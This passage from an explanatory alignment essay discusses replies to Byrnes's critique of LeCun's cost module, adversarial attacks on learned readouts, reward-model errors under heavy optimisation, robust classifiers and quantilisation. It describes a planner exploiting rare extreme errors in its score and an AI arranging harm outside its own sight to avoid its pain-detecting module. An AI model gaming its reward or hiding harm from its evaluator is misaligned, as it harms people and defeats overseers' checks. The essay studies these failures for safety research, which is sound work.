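One commenter thought that LeCun's cost module reads latent states instead of pixels. If so, the score might generalise better, but Byrnes saw no reason for the problem to disappear.

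Another commenter suggested training a model on large amounts of video before using any human ratings, then using a small classifier to infer people's feelings from the model's internal features. Byrnes replied that he had assumed engineers would do this, since it is standard practice, and that it wasn't the hard part. The suggestion answers the simplest version of the smiley-face objection, because a model trained on that much video should have good features for people, but it doesn't show what happens when a planner searches for plans that maximise the classifier's output.

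A third commenter proposed replacing the score with a prediction of how people today would judge the outcome if they were properly informed and free from manipulation. This resembles Hibbard's later remedy. Byrnes agreed that LeCun's sketch was easy to improve on, but said nobody had a proposal that gave strong reason to expect a safe result. The commenter acknowledged that it might be hard to make an AI pursue this standard even if the AI understood it.

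The most troubling reply was that an AI with an immutable drive against human pain might set events in motion that hurt people out of its sight. People who want to avoid guilt sometimes do something similar when they arrange not to hear about the harm they cause. The AI could do this without altering the module or giving it false input. This objection is strongest if the module evaluates only what the AI observes. LeCun's module would also evaluate predicted states, so it could detect hidden suffering if the world model represented it and the module could read that representation.

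### Why small changes can defeat an accurate readout

A readout that detects people can withstand ordinary disturbances and still fail under deliberate search. Suppose it takes a weighted sum of 10,000 numbers, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and reports a person when the sum reaches 0.7. An empty room scores 0. If random noise raises or lowers each number by 0.01, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.01. But if someone chooses the direction of each change to match the sign of its weight, the score rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, and the readout reports a person in an empty room.

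A readout that seems extremely reliable when engineers test it with random noise may still fail when a planner optimises against it. The planner usually can't adjust each pixel separately, but it can choose viewpoints, lighting and the arrangement of objects. If it evaluates imagined futures, it can also exploit errors in the world model that generates them.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes how the same mathematical method can both build a classifier and break it. Engineers use gradients, which show how a small change would affect the result, to adjust a network until it labels images correctly. An attacker uses gradients to adjust an image until the network labels it wrongly. Adversarial training puts such images into the training process. Aleksander Madry and colleagues formulated the task as

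min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the classifier with weights θ, x is an image, y is its correct label, and L measures how wrong the classifier is. The inner part finds the most damaging change δ of size at most ε, and the outer part adjusts the classifier to withstand it.

In the example, a readout that used a single reliable feature with a weight of 1 would be much harder to fool, because changing that feature by 0.01 would move the score by only 0.01. Adversarial training favours features like this. Any guarantee it gives covers only changes up to the chosen size. A mannequin differs from an empty room by far more than a little noise, so a classifier can be robust to small changes and still count mannequins as people.

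FAR.AI said in 2023 that all machine learning systems at the time were vulnerable to adversarial attack, and rejected the common assumption that the problem would go away as systems became more capable. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, by a computer security researcher, presents the field's history to alignment researchers as a warning.

### When a learned reward survives optimisation

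A reward model is a network that engineers train to predict how people would rate an outcome, so that a system can learn from its scores without asking people every time. Like the frozen score in Byrnes's example, it will sometimes be wrong. Its largest errors matter more than its average error.

Suppose the true values of a billion plans are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The plan with the highest score will score about 6.8 and have a true value of about 5.5, while the best plan available is worth about 6.1. Under heavy optimisation, the score overstates the chosen plan's value, but that plan is still nearly as good as the best.

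Suppose that one plan in a million also has an error far larger than any true value, and that these errors vary widely in size. The planner will choose the plan with the largest error. Its true value will be about 0 on average, no better than a random plan's. Engineers who tested the reward model on 10,000 random plans would have a 1% chance of finding one of these errors, so the two reward models would almost always look equally good.

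If a model's concept of a human is slightly blurred at the edges, a system that searches for whatever scores highly on that concept should still find humans. If the concept also has rare, extreme faults, the search will find those instead. Optimists and pessimists about learned concepts disagree partly about which case is more realistic.

### What robust classifiers would fix

Optimists regard adversarial images as a small, testable version of the whole problem. When researchers alter a picture of a dog until an ordinary classifier scores it highly as a cat, the result may still look like a dog. With a sufficiently robust classifier, the picture starts to look like a cat. By the same reasoning, a planner that maximises a robust score for diamonds should produce real diamonds, and one that maximises a robust score for healthy people should need real healthy people to achieve a high score.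 Designers could also make the classifier output its uncertainty, so that the planner avoids doubtful cases.

This would remove much of the danger from meaningless textures and molecular smiley faces. It would also let engineers measure progress by searching as hard as they can for high-scoring scenes and checking whether those scenes contain people. But the search has to be at least as good as the planner's, and people have to be able to recognise the errors it finds.

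Avoiding uncertain cases is a particular problem when the goal has to cover every human. A diamond maximiser that recognised only typically diamond-shaped stones would still make plenty of diamond, but a planner that favoured the people its detector recognised most confidently would neglect the others, who are often those who most need protection. Judging by the detectors tested on European streets and in the Montréal car park, it might pay less attention to people seen from the side or walking with a cane.

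*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* argues that GPT-4 was already good at judging what people want and generally followed their intended instructions instead of interpreting them literally. This is strong evidence against the idea that an AI can't learn such distinctions, and it makes Hibbard's confidence in learning more plausible. But sensible answers to ordinary questions don't show how a model would score the strangest of a billion plans. If a planner used the model's judgements as its goal, it would search for the cases where they were wrong.

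Designers can also make the planner search less hard. With a method called quantilisation, it would choose at random from the best-scoring 1% of plans instead of taking the top one. In the first illustration, that 1% is ten million of the billion plans, and at most about 1,000 of them would contain a serious error. The planner would then choose a mistaken plan at most about once in 10,000 decisions, instead of almost every time. But it would also give up the very best plans, and a robot making 10,000 such decisions a day could still make a serious mistake daily.
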